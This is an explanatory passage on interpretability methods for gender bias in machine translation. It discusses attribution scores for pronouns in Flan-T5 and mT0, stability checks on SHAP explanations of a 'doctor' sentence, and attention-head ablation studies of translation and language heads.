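An explanation is more convincing if acting on it works. *A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) studied translations of WinoMT into Spanish and German by two large instruction-following models, Flan-T5 and mT0. It used integrated gradients to measure the pronoun's attribution score for the translated profession. When the person was a woman, this score was about 14% lower in wrong translations than in correct ones. For men there was no consistent difference.

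The researchers concluded that the models tended to make too little use of the pronoun when they got a woman's gender wrong. So the researchers picked four sentences with very low pronoun scores, translated them correctly by hand, and put them at the start of the prompt as examples.

| Flan-T5's prompt | Correct gender, Spanish | Correct gender, German |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.1% | 67.5% |
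| Four random examples | 68.9% | 67.4% |
| Four examples with low pronoun scores | 72.2% | 69.8% |

Over half of the Spanish improvement came from having examples at all, so the scores can account for at most 3.3 points there and 2.4 in German. Some of that may instead come from having more feminine nouns in the prompt, which could by themselves lead to more feminine nouns in the output. Each WinoMT sentence mentions a second person whose gender is unknown, and the translator has to choose one. The table's best Spanish prompt made all these people feminine, while the random examples mixed the genders.

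The improvement was also uneven. Gender bias fell for therapists and sheriffs but rose for farmers and veterinarians. In German, the performance gap between stereotypical and other sentences widened.

Attanasio and colleagues showed that the scores are useful for choosing examples, but not that the model ignored the pronoun in any given sentence. They could have tested this directly by changing "she" to "he" in the low-scoring sentences and translating them again.

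### Rerunning the explanation with other settings

Editing the source sentence tests the interpretation of the SHAP scores, and rerunning SHAP tests whether the scores are stable enough to support that interpretation. Four such checks are worth doing for "El doctor".

The analyst could first rerun SHAP with a second baseline, replacing hidden words with suitable alternatives instead of "...", because a different stand-in can change which of two words ranks higher. If "doctor" favours "El" over "La" only when the stand-in is an ellipsis, the score may come from the gap in the sentence.

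The next check is to group the tokens differently. SHAP's tree may place "help" and "her" together or apart, which affects how they share credit. A tokenizer may also split a long job title into several pieces. Hackenbuchner and colleagues added up the scores of such pieces and listed this as a limitation, particularly for comparisons between models. Treating each whole word as one player, or trying another tree, shows whether the pronoun's low score depends on the grouping.

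A larger evaluation budget helps when the library has used up its model runs and divided a group's credit equally. The doctor sentence is short enough for a small model to score every masked version, which gives exact Shapley values without a tree. If the tokenizer leaves every word whole, the sentence has 13 tokens, including the full stop and the end marker, so there are only 8,192 masked versions. If the exact values disagree with the library's output, the exact values are the ones to use, although they still depend on the stand-in.

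The last rerun scores the source and the target prefix together. "El" doesn't need this because it comes first, but the noun after it may be masculine only because the article is. Yin and Neubig's formulas apply to both source and prefix tokens. In one of their English–French examples, "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today", the model must choose between "il" and "elle" for "it". The ordinary explanation highlights the English "vase". The contrastive one also highlights "nouveau vase" in the French prefix, where the masculine adjective shows the gender. If the analyst had scored only the source, "vase" would have received credit that partly belongs to the French words.

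If the contrastive score of "doctor" changes sign in any of these reruns, the original score is not a good reason to believe the reading. A sign change doesn't affect the results of the source edits, because they don't depend on a stand-in or a tree.

### What can the inside of the model add?

Some researchers look inside the network, rather than at the input, for the parts that do the translating. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each with its own weights for how much one position draws on the others. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that matter for translation in language models such as Gemma 3.

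They started with a prompt containing five example translations. In one damaged version, the examples were in a mixture of target languages. In another, they were in the right language but had nothing to do with their sources. The researchers ran the model on a damaged prompt, replaced the output of one head with its average output on good prompts, and measured how far the correct next token recovered:

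$$\Delta_l=\log p\bigl(y\mid\tilde c,\ a^{(l)}(\tilde c)\leftarrow\bar a^{(l)}(c)\bigr)-\log p(y\mid\tilde c)$$

Here c is a good prompt, c̃ is a damaged one, and y is the correct token. The output of head l is a⁽ˡ⁾, and a bar marks the average. Heads with a large Δ after the first kind of damage help set the target language ("language heads"), and those with a large Δ after the second kind help preserve the meaning ("translation heads"). Fewer than 1% of heads stood out in either case, and the two sets were mostly different.

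The researchers then switched heads off. In Gemma 3 12B, switching off 1% of the language heads made the model mix several languages in one sentence when it translated out of English. Switching off 1% of the translation heads made it repeat the source or translate badly. When translating into English, the model still wrote in English whichever heads were switched off, but it conveyed the meaning much less accurately without the translation heads. Switching off random heads didn't have these effects.

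This is good causal evidence that the two parts of the task depend on different heads, but those heads may also do other things. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that disabling ten heads important for translation also made a model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in a test that involved no translation.

Studies of attention heads show which components the model needs to translate at all, whereas SHAP is meant to show which English words the choice of "El doctor" depended on. A head that carried gender from "her" to the Spanish noun would connect the two. A few heads in the 2026 Italian study are candidates. They drew strongly on a feminine pronoun when the model wrote the profession the pronoun referred to, and hardly at all when the model wrote the other person's profession.

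But a model can attend to the pronoun without using it. One of these heads gave the pronoun a weight of 0.11 in Llama 2 and 0.17 in TowerBase, yet the share of correct pairs fell slightly, from 13.1% to 12.3%. Manna and colleagues call their attention results correlational.

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) took heads in a small translation model that gave a lot of weight to the relevant words and cut that weight to almost nothing. Accuracy didn't change significantly. They suspect that other heads supply the same information. If so, a single head can look useless when it is switched off, like "Maria" or "her" in the earlier example.

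Raising the weight can be more informative. Forcing one head to attend to the relevant word improved the model's accuracy on a German pronoun test by 3 percentage points, from 83.1%. One could do the same for "her" in the doctor sentence and see whether "La" becomes more likely. But a head that helps on average may not help in this sentence. Maka and colleagues used gradients to predict a head's effect, and for single examples the gradients changed sign as the weight increased.

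The correct attributions are unknown for attention heads, just as they are for words. When Lasnier and colleagues applied their method to a model from an earlier study, four of that study's top five heads reappeared as language heads, but the head that study ranked first had almost no effect. Whether to set a disabled head to zero or to its average is another choice of baseline. A claim that a particular head made the doctor masculine therefore needs evidence that changing the head turns "El doctor" into "La doctora", leaves the rest of the sentence alone, and has a larger effect than changing a random head.
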